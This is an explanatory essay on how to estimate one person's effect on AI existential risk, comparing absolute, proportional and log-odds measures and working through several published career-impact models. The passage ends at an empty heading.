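# Measuring one person's effect on existential risk: absolute estimates, comparisons and counterfactuals

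## What it means to say that one person changed the risk

An existential risk is a chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential. Many researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence poses such a risk, and a small professional field, usually called AI safety, works to lower it. People in that field, and those who fund or advise them, sometimes try to estimate how much one person lowers the risk. The estimates are very small. In a simple model from 2023, the median AI safety professional lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe by 31 microdooms, where a microdoom is one chance in a million.

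For that figure to be true, the probability of catastrophe must be 0.0031 percentage points lower with the professional's work than without it. If the risk were 20% without that work, it would be 19.9969% with it. Nobody can measure either probability, and the one without the work is for a world that never existed.

### The event and the units

People who estimate existential risk do not all count the same event. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*). Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why extinction alone is not an adequate definition. Humanity will eventually die out anyway, at the latest when the universe runs down, so only premature extinction can count. Some outcomes that people survive are also about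 as bad as extinction, such as a permanent world dictatorship or a war that leaves a few survivors at subsistence level forever.

People informally use "p(doom)" to mean someone's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, but they rarely say which outcomes they count. Someone who counts only extinction will tend to give a lower p(doom) than someone who also counts dictatorship, and will probably credit the same career with fewer microdooms.

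Grantmakers often prefer a larger unit, the basis point, which is one hundredth of a percentage point or 100 microdooms. The median professional in the 2023 model reduces risk by a little under a third of a basis point. The period over which risk is reduced matters as much as the unit. The charity evaluator SoGive, in *Thresholds 1: what does good look like for longtermism*, collected people's views on what a basis point is worth and could not always tell what they meant by it. Most seemed to mean reducing the whole century's risk by one basis point, but one respondent also gave a separate range for reducing the risk in every year of the century by that amount. When the yearly risk is low, the yearly reductions add up to almost a full percentage point over the century, about a hundred times the single basis point.

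### The counterfactual contribution

The quantity behind all such claims is the counterfactual contribution, or D for short:

D = P(catastrophe without the person's work) − P(catastrophe with it)

D is positive if the person lowered the risk and negative if they raised it. The sign may differ from what an onlooker would expect. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a bystander who pushes the paramedics aside and revives an injured person, but damages the person's spine. An onlooker would see the bystander save a life, but the paramedics would have saved it without the damage.

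D has a value only once we specify what "without the person's work" means. Linch (2021), in *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off...*, asked the Effective Altruism Forum how much money a basis point of existential risk is worth, and one reply applied the same subtraction to a whole group. The respondent imagined that the existential risk research community, roughly 100 people, had vanished along with everything it had ever produced, and guessed that their own worry about AI would at least double. If they currently put the risk from AI at 10%, D for the group would be at least ten percentage points. Having the same people stop work tomorrow would remove much less, because their past results would remain. Withdrawing only their funding is different again because, as the respondent noted, some of them would carry on in their spare time.

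D and p(doom) are different quantities, and a high value of one tells very little about the other.

| Case | Risk without the person | Risk with the person | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, no influence on it | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| High risk, small influence | 50% | 49.9969% | 31 microdooms |
| Low risk, small influence | 1% | 0.9969% | 31 microdooms |

The first row describes most people alive, if the risk is 50%. The distinction matters when someone asks whether AI safety work is a "Pascal's mugging", a demand to act on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. That question is about D, so pointing to a high p(doom) does not answer it.

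A stated p(doom) usually already accounts for the efforts people are expected to make. For someone who has worked in the field for years, it is therefore the risk with their work, which is the second term of the subtraction. For a student deciding whether to join, it is closer to the first term, the risk without their work.

There is one firm link between the two quantities: nobody can remove more risk than there is. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a group of concerned participants put it at 25%. On the sceptics' figure the entire risk amounts to 1,000 microdooms, and 33 people at 31 microdooms each would more than abolish it, if their contributions simply added up. The 2023 model has 350 people in the field. So a sceptic of this kind has to reject the figure of 31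 however highly they think of safety research, while the concerned group, with 250,000 microdooms to remove, could accept it without strain. (The model's maker assumed a risk above 20%.)

There are two easily confused ways to work out the first term of D, the probability of catastrophe given that the person did not do the work. The first, which philosophers call conditioning, is to work out what one would believe on learning that the person had not done it. Suppose a respected researcher leaves the field. An observer who hears of it may become more worried about AI, thinking that the researcher perhaps knew something. But the danger was already there, so the observer's extra worry does not measure what the research was worth. The second, counterfactual imaging, is to work out what would have followed from the absence itself. One takes each way the world might be, removes the person's work,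 holds fixed whatever the work did not cause, and calculates how much more probable catastrophe becomes.

Greaves illustrates the difference with a dictatorship that has made itself permanent, which only its inner circle knows. When the public finds out, the future looks worse to them, although the discovery itself makes nothing worse. Greaves uses the case to argue, without claiming that the argument is conclusive, that a definition of existential catastrophe should be based on imaging. The same reasoning applies to D, which is meant to measure what someone's work causes.

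### Two things called "relative"

Two sources use "relative" for unrelated ideas, which need separate names. The maker of the 2023 model warns that its reductions are absolute and not relative, where "relative" means a share of the starting risk. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, lists "relative value comparison" among the ways to evaluate a project, which means asking people how much they value one project against another.

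An absolute risk reduction is the fall in percentage points, and a proportional risk reduction is the fall as a share of the starting risk. Going from 20% to 19% is an absolute reduction of one point and a proportional reduction of 5%. A comparative estimate, or value ratio, is a judgement of how many times as large one contribution is as another. If A averts 60 microdooms and B averts 20, the value ratio is three. It would still be three if the true figures were 0.6 and 0.2, so somebody might be fairly sure of the ratio and have almost no idea of the amounts. If A and B work against the same starting risk, dividing their absolute reductions gives the same ratio as dividing their proportional reductions.

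### Whose probabilities these are

We can estimate a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it many times, but an existential catastrophe happens at most once. If probability is equated with observed frequency, the probability of a one-off event can only be 0 or 1, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* calls the problem of the single case. We also cannot test the counterfactual by experiment. NunoSempere rules out randomized trials of ways to reduce existential risk because we cannot start several possible worlds and try a different strategy in each.

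That leaves the people who make these estimates with probability as degree of belief. In the classic definition, someone's probability for an event is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays one unit if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If a person's work lowers the risk by 31 microdooms, a bet that pays £1 million on catastrophe should be £31 cheaper with them at work than without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates where this definition fails with the example of a man in Britain who, before the solar eclipse of 1999, placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world came to an end. The usual solution is to ask what price someone would regard as fair, whether or not they ever place the bet.

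So a p(doom) describes the state of a believer's knowledge, not a property of the world, as the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* puts it, and the theory requires only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent with one another. D is the difference between two such beliefs. Greaves also discusses two stricter readings: evidential probability, which is how strongly the available evidence supports a claim whatever anyone believes, and objective chance, as when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If two people are reporting their own beliefs, one can credit a researcher with 3 microdooms and the other credit the same researcher with 300 without contradicting each other. But if both claim to report what the evidence supports, and they share the same evidence and it supports only one answer, at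 least one of them is wrong.

### Before and after the outcome

Everything so far concerns estimates made in advance. A verdict after the outcome has a different form. Compare what happens with the person's work and what would have happened without it, and there are four possibilities: catastrophe either way, survival either way, catastrophe only without the work, and catastrophe only with it. The cases where the work makes no difference cancel in the subtraction, which leaves:

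D = P(the work prevents a catastrophe) − P(the work causes one)

An estimate of 31 microdooms could mean that a person has a 31 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe and no chance of causing one. It could also mean that they have a 1,031 in a million chance of preventing one and a 1,000 in a million chance of causing one. After the fact, the person either made the difference between catastrophe and survival or did not, and almost no one will have made it. That would not show that the earlier estimate was wrong, because unlikely outcomes usually do not happen.

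Learning later that humanity survived does very little to check the earlier estimate. In the example of a 20% risk, the probability of survival was 80% without the person and 80.0031% with them, so survival was almost as likely if they did nothing as if they contributed. Survival also doesn't show what would have happened without them. The EA Forum's *Counterfactual reasoning* notes that, even after an action, it often remains quite uncertain what would have happened had one acted otherwise.

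After-the-fact verdicts can also be useless as guides to action. Greaves imagines someone who helps a stranger across the road and, through a long chain of accidents about who meets whom and which children are born, causes a totalitarian takeover a century later. In hindsight the helper did enormous harm, but beforehand they had no reason to expect it, and walking past might just as easily have led to the same outcome. The before-the-fact D is therefore the relevant one for someone choosing what to do.

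### Intervals and orders of magnitude

Estimators who are unsure of D often give a range. A 90% interval is a range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. For a degree of belief, the "true value" is best read as the figure the estimator would settle on after much more evidence and thought. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

Suppose someone's 90% interval for a researcher's D runs from 3 to 300 microdooms. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 30, which is ten times the bottom and a tenth of the top. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on that scale, the average is about 80 microdooms, because the possible values above 30 lie much further from it than those below. Two people with the same beliefs can therefore report 30 and 80, one giving the midpoint and the other the average.

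Real ranges are often wider. In a model of AI safety research, NunoSempere assumed that the field had reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2% and contained between 300 and 10,000 people. Dividing the smallest effect by the largest headcount gives 0.01 microdooms per person, while dividing the largest effect by the smallest headcount gives 67, nearly four orders of magnitude more. Both extremes are unlikely to hold at once, and treating the inputs as independent 90% intervals gives a narrower range of roughly 0.03 to 20 microdooms per person. The 2023 model's estimate of 31 for the median professional is above that range, and its average is higher still. SoGive, which commissioned NunoSempere's work, suspected that the true effect might be larger and the field smaller, and either change would bring the two models' estimates closer together.

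Estimates can vary just as widely within a single piece of work. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, from April 2026, has a low case in which the whole field saves an expected 8.3 million years of life and a median case in which it saves 12.5 billion, about 1,500 times as many. A factor of six comes from the number of years at stake. The remaining factor of 250 comes from the guess at what research achieves, which is a 1% chance of a 1% reduction in the low case and a 50% chance of a 5% reduction in the median case.

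### Who makes these estimates

Some people make these estimates to help them choose a career. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety*, built a calculator that stops counting a person's work once AI reaches general human-level ability, so a student who graduates in 2029 may have only 3.6 useful working years. Hazem is least confident in the input for how much safety research helps. A month later, Hazem added a correction. The post had attributed a 0.75% probability of AI catastrophe to the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose estimate was 25%, and had cited a forecast that does not exist. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions lead to.

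Grantmakers want to know how much it costs to reduce risk by a given amount. Linch was comfortable with funding work that reliably removes a basis point of risk for about $100 million, or $1 million per microdoom, and leaned against funding work that costs $1 billion per basis point. Linch called these thoughts very fragile and later worried that too many decisions would be based on them.

Critics doubt that such estimates should carry any weight. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe them as speculation disguised by "pseudo-quantification". Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for unique events are useful, including for policy. Lohn takes a position between them, arguing that most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes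 from ignorance rather than randomness, and that a single probability hides the extent of that ignorance. Lohn therefore recommends that policymakers also ask each expert how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is.

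## Absolute, proportional and log-odds scales

Suppose a researcher's work lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe from 20% to 19.998%. This is a reduction of 20 microdooms on the absolute scale, and it removes 0.01% of the risk on the proportional scale. It also raises humanity's log-odds of survival by about 0.00018 bits.

The three figures are interchangeable as long as everyone agrees that the starting risk is 20%, but they give different results when applied to another starting risk. If the risk is 2% and the work still removes 0.01% of it, the researcher averts 2 microdooms instead of 20. Estimates of the starting risk vary widely. The figures in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) go up to 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. So anyone who uses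 someone else's estimate of a person's contribution, but has a different p(doom), must decide which of the three figures to keep.

### Converting between the scales

The odds of survival are the probability of survival divided by the probability of catastrophe. At an 80% chance of survival the odds are 4 to 1. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. If we take the logarithm to base 2, the unit is the bit, and adding one bit doubles the odds. For small changes, the conversion is:

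change in survival probability ≈ s(1 − s) × change in log-odds

Here s is the probability of survival and the log-odds are in natural logarithms, so a change in bits must first be multiplied by 0.693. At s = 50%, a contribution of 0.001 bit equals 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.000693, or about 173 microdooms. The same contribution equals 33 microdooms at s = 95% and only 7 at s = 1%. The factor s(1 − s) is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%, so a given change in log-odds raises the probability of survival most when the outcome is most uncertain.

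The table takes the researcher from the first paragraph and holds each of the three figures constant in turn. The entries are microdooms averted.

| Starting risk | 20 microdooms held constant | 0.01% of the risk held constant | 0.00018 bits held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 20 | 50 | 31 |
| 99% | 20 | 99 | 1.2 |

At low risk, the proportional and log-odds scales nearly agree. Medical statisticians rely on the same approximation, which *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta‐analysis* limits to risks below about 10%. At high risk, the two scales diverge. On Yampolskiy's figure of 99.99%, removing 0.01% of the risk would double humanity's chance of survival, from 0.01% to 0.02%. That is a change of one bit in log-odds, more than 5,000 times the effect of the same proportional cut at a risk of 20%.

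### "Death with Dignity"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, brought the log-odds scale into this debate. In April 2022 he argued that humanity was almost certain to lose control of AI and die. By that estimate, almost nothing one person does will noticeably change the absolute probability of survival. Even doubling it from 0.001% to 0.002% averts just 10 microdooms. Yudkowsky proposed measuring contributions in log-odds of survival instead, and called the units "dignity". On this scale, the doubling counts as one bit, as much as going from even odds to 2 to 1.

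*MIRI's death with dignity but in 80 seconds* describes this as a change of goal, from humanity surviving to raising the log-odds of survival through one's own actions. Humanity either survives or does not, but a person can achieve the new goal to varying degrees, even if humanity does not survive.

An advantage of bits is that they add up. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1% and ten projects each contribute one bit. Together they multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the chance of survival to about 51%. The first project adds only 0.1 percentage points and the tenth adds almost 17, yet each gets the same credit in bits. That seems reasonable if all ten projects are going to happen, since the tenth could not have achieved so much without the other nine. If the other nine never happen, the first still counts as one bit, even though it raises the chance of survival by only 0.1 percentage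 points.

One reader pointed out a problem with log-odds as a goal. A gamble that is equally likely to lead to a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival is better than a plan that gives a 0.5% chance, because the gamble's overall chance is 0.55%. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of about 0.32%, so someone who maximises average log-odds will choose the worse plan. Yudkowsky replied that the long-term goal is still the absolute probability, and that log-odds are a guide for the short term, when the chances are low and many opportunities to improve them lie ahead, much as a gambler with many bets to come stakes only a fraction of the bankroll on each.

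That reply treats log-odds as a way to keep track of progress, while the absolute change is what ultimately matters. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the log-odds goal for the sake of argument and objects only to the word "dignity", which its author finds demotivating.

### What must stay constant

People with very different p(doom)s may still agree on a proportional effect. In the study that Lohn cites, the sceptics put the risk at 0.1% and the concerned participants put it at 25%. Both groups could accept that a certain researcher removes 0.01% of the risk, which is 0.1 microdooms for the sceptics and 25 for the concerned. They could instead agree on how many bits the researcher takes off the log-odds. They can agree on both measures only when all the risks are low, and then only approximately. To agree on either, they have to assume something about how the work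 acts.

Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, prove a general version of this point for medical treatments. For any of the usual measures of an effect, they can construct a process in which that measure captures the treatment's effect separately from the starting risk. For existential risk, the processes might look like this:

- The absolute effect is constant if the work closes one particular route to catastrophe, people agree on how likely that route is, and they disagree only about other routes that would not occur together with it.
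- The proportional effect is constant if the work would stop a fixed share of catastrophes, say one in 10,000, whatever their number.
- The log-odds effect is constant if survival depends on whether humanity's preparation exceeds the difficulty of the problem, and the work adds a fixed amount to the preparation. (The uncertainty about the difficulty must also follow a particular bell-shaped curve, the logistic distribution.) The addition then matters most when preparation and difficulty are closely matched.

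Which of these is right depends on what the researcher does and on why people disagree about the starting risk, so nobody can check it by looking at the size of the estimate.

### The same choice in medicine

Doctors face this problem, with much better data, when they use a trial to predict a drug's effect on a patient whose starting risk differs from that of the people in the trial. Colnet and colleagues use the example of drugs for high blood pressure. Among people with a moderate risk of stroke, about 20% over five years, the drugs lowered the risk by 8 percentage points. Among people with a mild risk, about 1.5%, they lowered it by 0.6 points. The absolute effects differ by a factor of 13, but the drugs removed 40% of the risk in both groups.

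The absolute effect still matters to the patient. Doctors often express it as the number needed to treat, which is how many people must take the drug to prevent one stroke. This number is one divided by the absolute reduction. It is 13 for the moderate-risk group and 167 for the mild-risk group, so a patient at mild risk has much less reason to put up with side effects. Mandell, in *Economic Analyses in Clinical Decision Making*, considers the absolute change more relevant to an individual patient and the proportional change more relevant to testing whether a therapy works.

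The 2023 model's figure for the median professional, 31 microdooms, corresponds to a number needed to treat of about 32,000. With worlds in place of patients, this means that if one such professional were added to each of 32,000 separate worlds, we would expect one world to escape a catastrophe it would otherwise have suffered.

Doctors often combine the two scales by estimating a patient's starting risk and applying the proportional effect from a trial. The handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, recommends this procedure. The equivalent for existential risk is to multiply one's own p(doom) by a proportional reduction taken from another source. This is sound only if proportional effects carry over from one starting risk to another.

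Some evidence suggests that in medicine relative effects carry over better than absolute effects. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, reanalysed 64,929 Cochrane meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies of the same treatment. For each one, they calculated how much of the variation between studies reflected real differences in effect rather than sampling error, using the absolute difference in risk, the risk ratio (the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it) and the odds ratio (the same division using odds). In about 40% of the meta-analyses, this share was more than one percentage point higher for the absolute difference than for the ratios. The reverse was true in only 10 to 15%.

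This moderately supports proportional over absolute effects, but it hardly helps in choosing between proportional and log-odds effects, because the two ratios performed about equally well. Zhao and colleagues also warn that their measure of variation is very uncertain, particularly where studies are few or events rare, and they offer their findings as supporting evidence, not proof. Colnet and colleagues argue that absolute effects are easier to carry over in one respect, because an analyst has to adjust only for the traits that change the treatment's effect, not those that change only the starting risk. But this adjustment requires data on how the effect varies with those traits, and no comparable data exist for existential risk.

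### The dispute over odds ratios

Some epidemiologists want to abandon the risk ratio. Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020), in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, recommend reporting odds ratios and using them to calculate the absolute risk and number needed to treat for each starting risk. A later paper, *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk*, makes the same case. A constant odds ratio is a constant change in log-odds, so this is the medical counterpart of counting in bits.

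Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues disagree in *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021). They argue that the right measure depends on how a treatment works. They build on the physician Mindel Sheps, who in 1958 recommended counting the dead when a treatment lowers a risk and counting the living when it raises one. Penicillin illustrates both cases. It prevents rheumatic fever in patients whose bacteria are susceptible to it. If the share of patients with susceptible bacteria is the same everywhere, penicillin prevents the same share of rheumatic fever cases everywhere, and the risk ratio is constant. Penicillin also causes severe allergic reactions in people with a particular susceptibility. If that susceptibility is equally common everywhere, the drug harms a fixed share of those who would otherwise have been fine. The survival ratio, which is the chance of escaping the reaction with treatment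 divided by the chance without it, is then constant. Both results require that the drug never has the opposite effect and that susceptibility is unrelated to the starting risk.

The choice of scale can change a prediction drastically. A study in Israel found that a Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, by 3.2. For a patient with an unusually high starting risk of 1%, applying that risk ratio gives a risk of 3.2% after vaccination, while applying the survival ratio from the same study gives about 1.003%.

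Huitfeldt and colleagues make an exception to Sheps's rule for deaths from any cause, because no treatment makes a patient safe from everything. The exception matters for existential risk, where the total usually covers several dangers. Suppose two people agree that misaligned AI carries a 10% risk and that a researcher removes 0.01% of it, or 10 microdooms. One thinks there is no other danger, while the other thinks there is also an independent one-in-three chance that deliberate misuse of AI causes a catastrophe, which brings the total risk to 40%. The second person should credit the researcher with only 6.7 microdooms, because in a third of the cases where the research prevents the first catastrophe, the second happens anyway. Applying the 0.01% to the total risk would wrongly give 40 microdooms. A proportional effect therefore has to be applied only to the risk that the work addresses,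 and a higher estimate of the other risks makes the contribution smaller.

Huitfeldt and colleagues give an impossibility result that counts against the odds ratio. If two populations have the same mix of people who do and do not respond to a treatment, that shared mix cannot make the odds ratio the same in both, unless the treatment does nothing or the populations also have the same starting risk. The difficulty is that a population's odds ratio need not be an average of the odds ratios in its subgroups. Colnet and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the odds ratio is 0.17 among both women and men, but 0.26 overall.

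The same thing can happen with one person's p(doom). Suppose it is 50% because they give equal weight to two views, one on which AI is easy to control and survival is 95% likely, and one on which it is hard and survival is 5% likely. A contribution of 0.001 bit reduces the risk by 33 microdooms on either view, and therefore by 33 overall. Putting the overall 50% into the conversion formula gives 173, which is more than five times too high. Proportional reductions do not have this problem. A reduction of 0.01% of the risk is 5 microdooms on the first view and 95 on the second, and the average of 50 is exactly 0.01% of the overall risk. Anyone who converts bits into microdooms therefore needs to know the separate probabilities that were averaged to get their p(doom).

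### Risk per period and total risk

A commenter on the 2023 model disputed its maker's claim that microdooms give a common unit to people who disagree about the future. Microdooms measure reductions in total existential risk. The commenter argued that two people can agree on how much a project lowers the risk over a given period, yet one may think it averts 100 times as many microdooms as the other does, because they disagree about how long the danger will last.

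To see how this works, take a project that lowers this century's risk by 20 microdooms and has no effect afterwards. If the danger ends with the century, total risk also falls by 20 microdooms. If the danger continues, the project helps only if humanity also survives every later period:

reduction in total risk = reduction this century × probability of surviving all later periods

With 99 further centuries at a risk of about 4.5% each, the chance of surviving them all is roughly 1%, so the project averts 0.2 microdooms in total, which accounts for the hundredfold difference. The size of the difference depends on how high the later risk is as well as how long it lasts. At 1% per century, the same 99 centuries would reduce the contribution only to about 7 microdooms.

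In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that neglecting this distinction is one of three mistakes that inflate the value of reducing existential risk. He argues that correcting all three might lower that value enough to threaten the moral case for trying to reduce the risk. According to a summary of the paper, he broadly assumes that humanity is not in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety. Defenders of existential risk reduction reply that most of its expected value comes from the possibility that we are in one, in which case this century's risk and the total risk are almost the same.

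The absolute effects of a lasting improvement add up over time, as with SoGive's yearly reductions, but its proportional effect hardly changes while the total risk is small. According to *Estimation of Effect Heterogeneity in Rare Events Meta-Analysis*, a major reason medical researchers often prefer ratios to absolute differences is that a ratio does not depend on how long the trial lasted. But patients in a trial usually keep taking the drug, whereas a researcher's contribution may stop mattering once the AI systems it was designed for are obsolete. Even a lasting improvement has a smaller proportional effect on the total risk if the danger continues long enough. A project that removed 40% of a 4.5% risk in each of 100 centuries would lower the total risk only from 99% to about 94%.

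## Building an absolute estimate factor by factor

Nobody can measure D directly, so people who want a figure multiply several quantities that seem easier to guess. Most of these calculations have the same form:

D = starting risk × share of that risk the field removes × the person's share of the field's effect × the part nobody else would have done

Suppose the starting risk is 20% and a field of 1,100 people reduces it by 5% of its value. That is a reduction of one percentage point, or 10,000 microdooms, which is about 9 per person if divided equally. If someone else would have done 70% of this person's work anyway, the person's counterfactual effect is about 2.7 microdooms.

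The share of risk that the field removes is a proportional reduction. An estimator who states the field's effect in percentage points has already accounted for the starting risk and must leave that factor out. If the starting risk is 20%, multiplying by it again makes the answer five times too small.

### Three models from 2023

The figure of 31 microdooms for the median professional comes from Nikola Jurkovic's *microdooms averted by working on ai safety* (2023), which contains three models. All three measure the field's effect in percentage points, and none includes a factor for work that someone else would have done anyway.

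The logarithmic model assumes that every doubling of the workforce lowers the risk by the same amount. Jurkovic picks an "ideal" workforce of N people and assumes that it would lower the risk by R, compared with having no workforce at all. With n people already at work, one more adds:

D = R × ln((n + 1)/n) / ln(N)

Jurkovic sets R at 20 percentage points, n at 350 and N at 100,000. The logarithm of 351/350 is 0.00285 and the logarithm of 100,000 is 11.5, so D is 0.2 × 0.00285 / 11.5, or a little under 50 microdooms. Jurkovic reports it as 49. The result depends only weakly on the ideal size, N, and raising N to 10 million people lowers it only to 35. But D is proportional to R, which is a guess, and almost inversely proportional to the current size of the field, n.

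The linear model assumes that growth from 350 to 10,000 people would lower the risk by 10 percentage points, and that each newcomer contributes equally. Dividing 10 points by 9,650 newcomers gives about 10 microdooms each. In the logarithmic model, the same newcomers lower the risk by only 5.8 points in total, but the first to join contribute much more than they do in the linear model.

The Pareto model assumes that 350 people already in the field have lowered the risk by 10 percentage points, an average of 286 microdooms each, and that 10% of them account for 90% of the effect. The median is then 31 microdooms, and even someone at the 90th percentile, with 269, falls below the average.

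The estimate also requires a guess about how unequal people's contributions are. Hazem cites a study of Norwegian universities in which the less productive half of researchers produced about 15% of the output. If safety professionals' contributions were distributed the same way and averaged 286 microdooms, the lower half would average 86. In Jurkovic's Pareto model, the lower half averages about 19. Publication counts may well understate the inequality, since one important result could matter more than a hundred ordinary papers, but nobody has data on how risk reduction is distributed.

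A newcomer who has no idea where they will rank should use the average, because they have some chance of ending up at the top, but someone who has worked in the field for years and knows their work is typical should use the median.

### What one more person adds

Jurkovic's estimates of 286 and 49 microdooms describe almost the same field, but 286 is the average contribution per person and 49 is the marginal one. In the logarithmic model, the first 350 people lower the risk by 10.2 percentage points, an average of 291 microdooms each, while the 351st person lowers it by only 49. For a field of n people, the average in this model is always larger than the marginal contribution by a factor of ln(n), which is 5.9 for 350 people and 7 for 1,100.

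Someone deciding whether to join needs the marginal figure. The one earlier attempt Hazem found, a 2022 table by Jordan Taylor, originally used the average. In one scenario, Taylor assumed a 10% chance that alignment researchers would avert a disaster that would otherwise happen, and divided it by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that 500 people would surely have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have. If so, the second 500 add less than the first 500, and the next person adds less than the average.

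Taylor then added a correction based on an easier question, how much the field would achieve if it were half the size. The correction assumes that each additional person's contribution shrinks exponentially as the field grows. One more person adds 46% of the average person's contribution if half the people would achieve two-thirds of the effect, but only 18% if half would achieve 80% of it.

The critic proposed instead that each doubling of total effort removes a fixed share of the risk, perhaps 5% to 10%. This is close to Jurkovic's logarithmic model, where each doubling removes 1.2 percentage points, or 6% of a 20% risk. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both numbers are guesses.

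Another commenter doubted that anyone could write down how results depend on the number of people. Returns to adding people might even increase over some range. One brilliant researcher might have no hope of making AI safe alone, but an organisation of such people might succeed. The person who completes the organisation would then add more than the average member.

### How many people are in the field

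Jurkovic's figure of 350 people is out of date. Hazem uses a September 2025 count of about 600 people in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy. With n = 1,100, the logarithmic model gives 16 microdooms for one more person, down from 49. The linear model still gives 10, because it assumes each newcomer adds the same amount however large the field is.

Figures for 2026 are rougher. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, only a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI. If the number is 3,000, the logarithmic model gives 6 microdooms.

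The answer also depends on who counts as part of the field. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the business intelligence firm Glass.ai found 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The 2025 count had put about 105 people at the first three companies and none at xAI. But Glass.ai included people who protect users' mental health and people on temporary fellowships, whose work may have little to do with existential risk. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called its figures too low. Replacing the 105 with 373 would raise the 2025 total to nearly 1,400 and lower the marginal contribution to about 13 microdooms.

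People who join later also change the estimate for someone already in the field, as a commenter on Jurkovic's models pointed out. If someone became the 351st member of the field in 2023, and the field would have grown to about 1,100 people with or without them, their absence would leave it one person short of 1,100. Their contribution in the logarithmic model is then 16 microdooms, down from 49 when they joined. They contribute more if their early work made later work more productive or drew other people in, but a model based only on headcount cannot represent this.

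### Two estimates from April 2026

Hazem's calculator measures the field in researcher-years instead of people. Because junior researchers produce less than senior ones, the 3.6 working years of a student who graduates in 2029 count as 1.7 years of average research, out of about 15,000 for the whole field. The other main inputs are:

- a 0.75% starting risk of AI catastrophe
- a 5% proportional reduction in that risk for every doubling of total research effort
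- a 30% chance that nobody equally good would have filled the role, which Hazem calls a judgement call

Multiplying these together gives only about 0.02 microdooms for the career. The result looks large when Hazem converts it into money, because the calculator puts about 90 billion present and future people at stake. To do as much good by donating to the charities that GiveWell recommends for saving lives cheaply, the student would have to give about $5.1 million a year. (Working back from Hazem's total of $13.6 million for the career gives 0.03 to 0.04 microdooms, so the spreadsheet must treat at least one input differently from the written description.)

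Halving the starting risk to 0.38% roughly halves the result, to about $2.5 million a year. Hazem says that lowering the effect of each doubling from 5% to 3% reduces the result to $1 million, but a proportional fall would give about $3 million. Hazem later admitted an error that changes the result much more. The forecasting group Samotsvety's real estimate of the starting risk was 25%, not 0.75%. Using 25% and keeping the other inputs multiplies the results by 33, to about 0.6 microdooms and $170 million a year. The Samotsvety member who reported the error said that their own independent estimate was close to the corrected one.

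Hazem also writes that the whole field might reduce the risk by 0.03 to 3 percentage points, depending mainly on how much research helps. A 3-point reduction is impossible if the starting risk is 0.75%, but possible if the starting risk is 25% or if Hazem meant 3% of the risk.

The other estimate from April 2026, which counts years of life, divides the field's total effect equally among its members. Each of the 10,000 researchers in the low case saves 830 years, and each of the 2,500 in the median case saves 5 million. Saving one life therefore takes about a year of work in the low case and about five minutes in the median case.

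That estimate has no factor for the starting risk. It multiplies all the years people would live after the expected extinction date by the chance and size of the field's effect, as if extinction were otherwise certain. On this reading, it gives 0.01 microdooms per researcher in the low case and 10 in the median case. If the starting risk were 20% and the field removed a share of it, both figures would be a fifth as large.

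The table puts the estimates in the same unit. The figures for Hazem and the life-years estimate follow from their stated inputs.

| Estimate | Effect of the field | Size of the field | Microdooms per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic, logarithmic | 20 points at 100,000 people | 350 | 49 (marginal) |
| Jurkovic, linear | 10 points from growth to 10,000 people | 350 | 10 (marginal) |
| Jurkovic, Pareto | 10 points so far | 350 | 286 (average), 31 (median) |
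| Hazem, original risk of 0.75% | 5% of the risk per doubling | 15,000 researcher-years | 0.02 (marginal) |
| Hazem, corrected risk of 25% | 5% of the risk per doubling | 15,000 researcher-years | 0.6 (marginal) |
| Life-years, low case | 0.01 points | 10,000 | 0.01 (average) |
| Life-years, median case | 2.5 points | 2,500 | 10 (average) |

Only Hazem's figures allow for the chance that someone else would have filled the role. None of the estimates allows for work that increases the risk, which one commenter considered the biggest gap in Hazem's model.

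### A race between two dates

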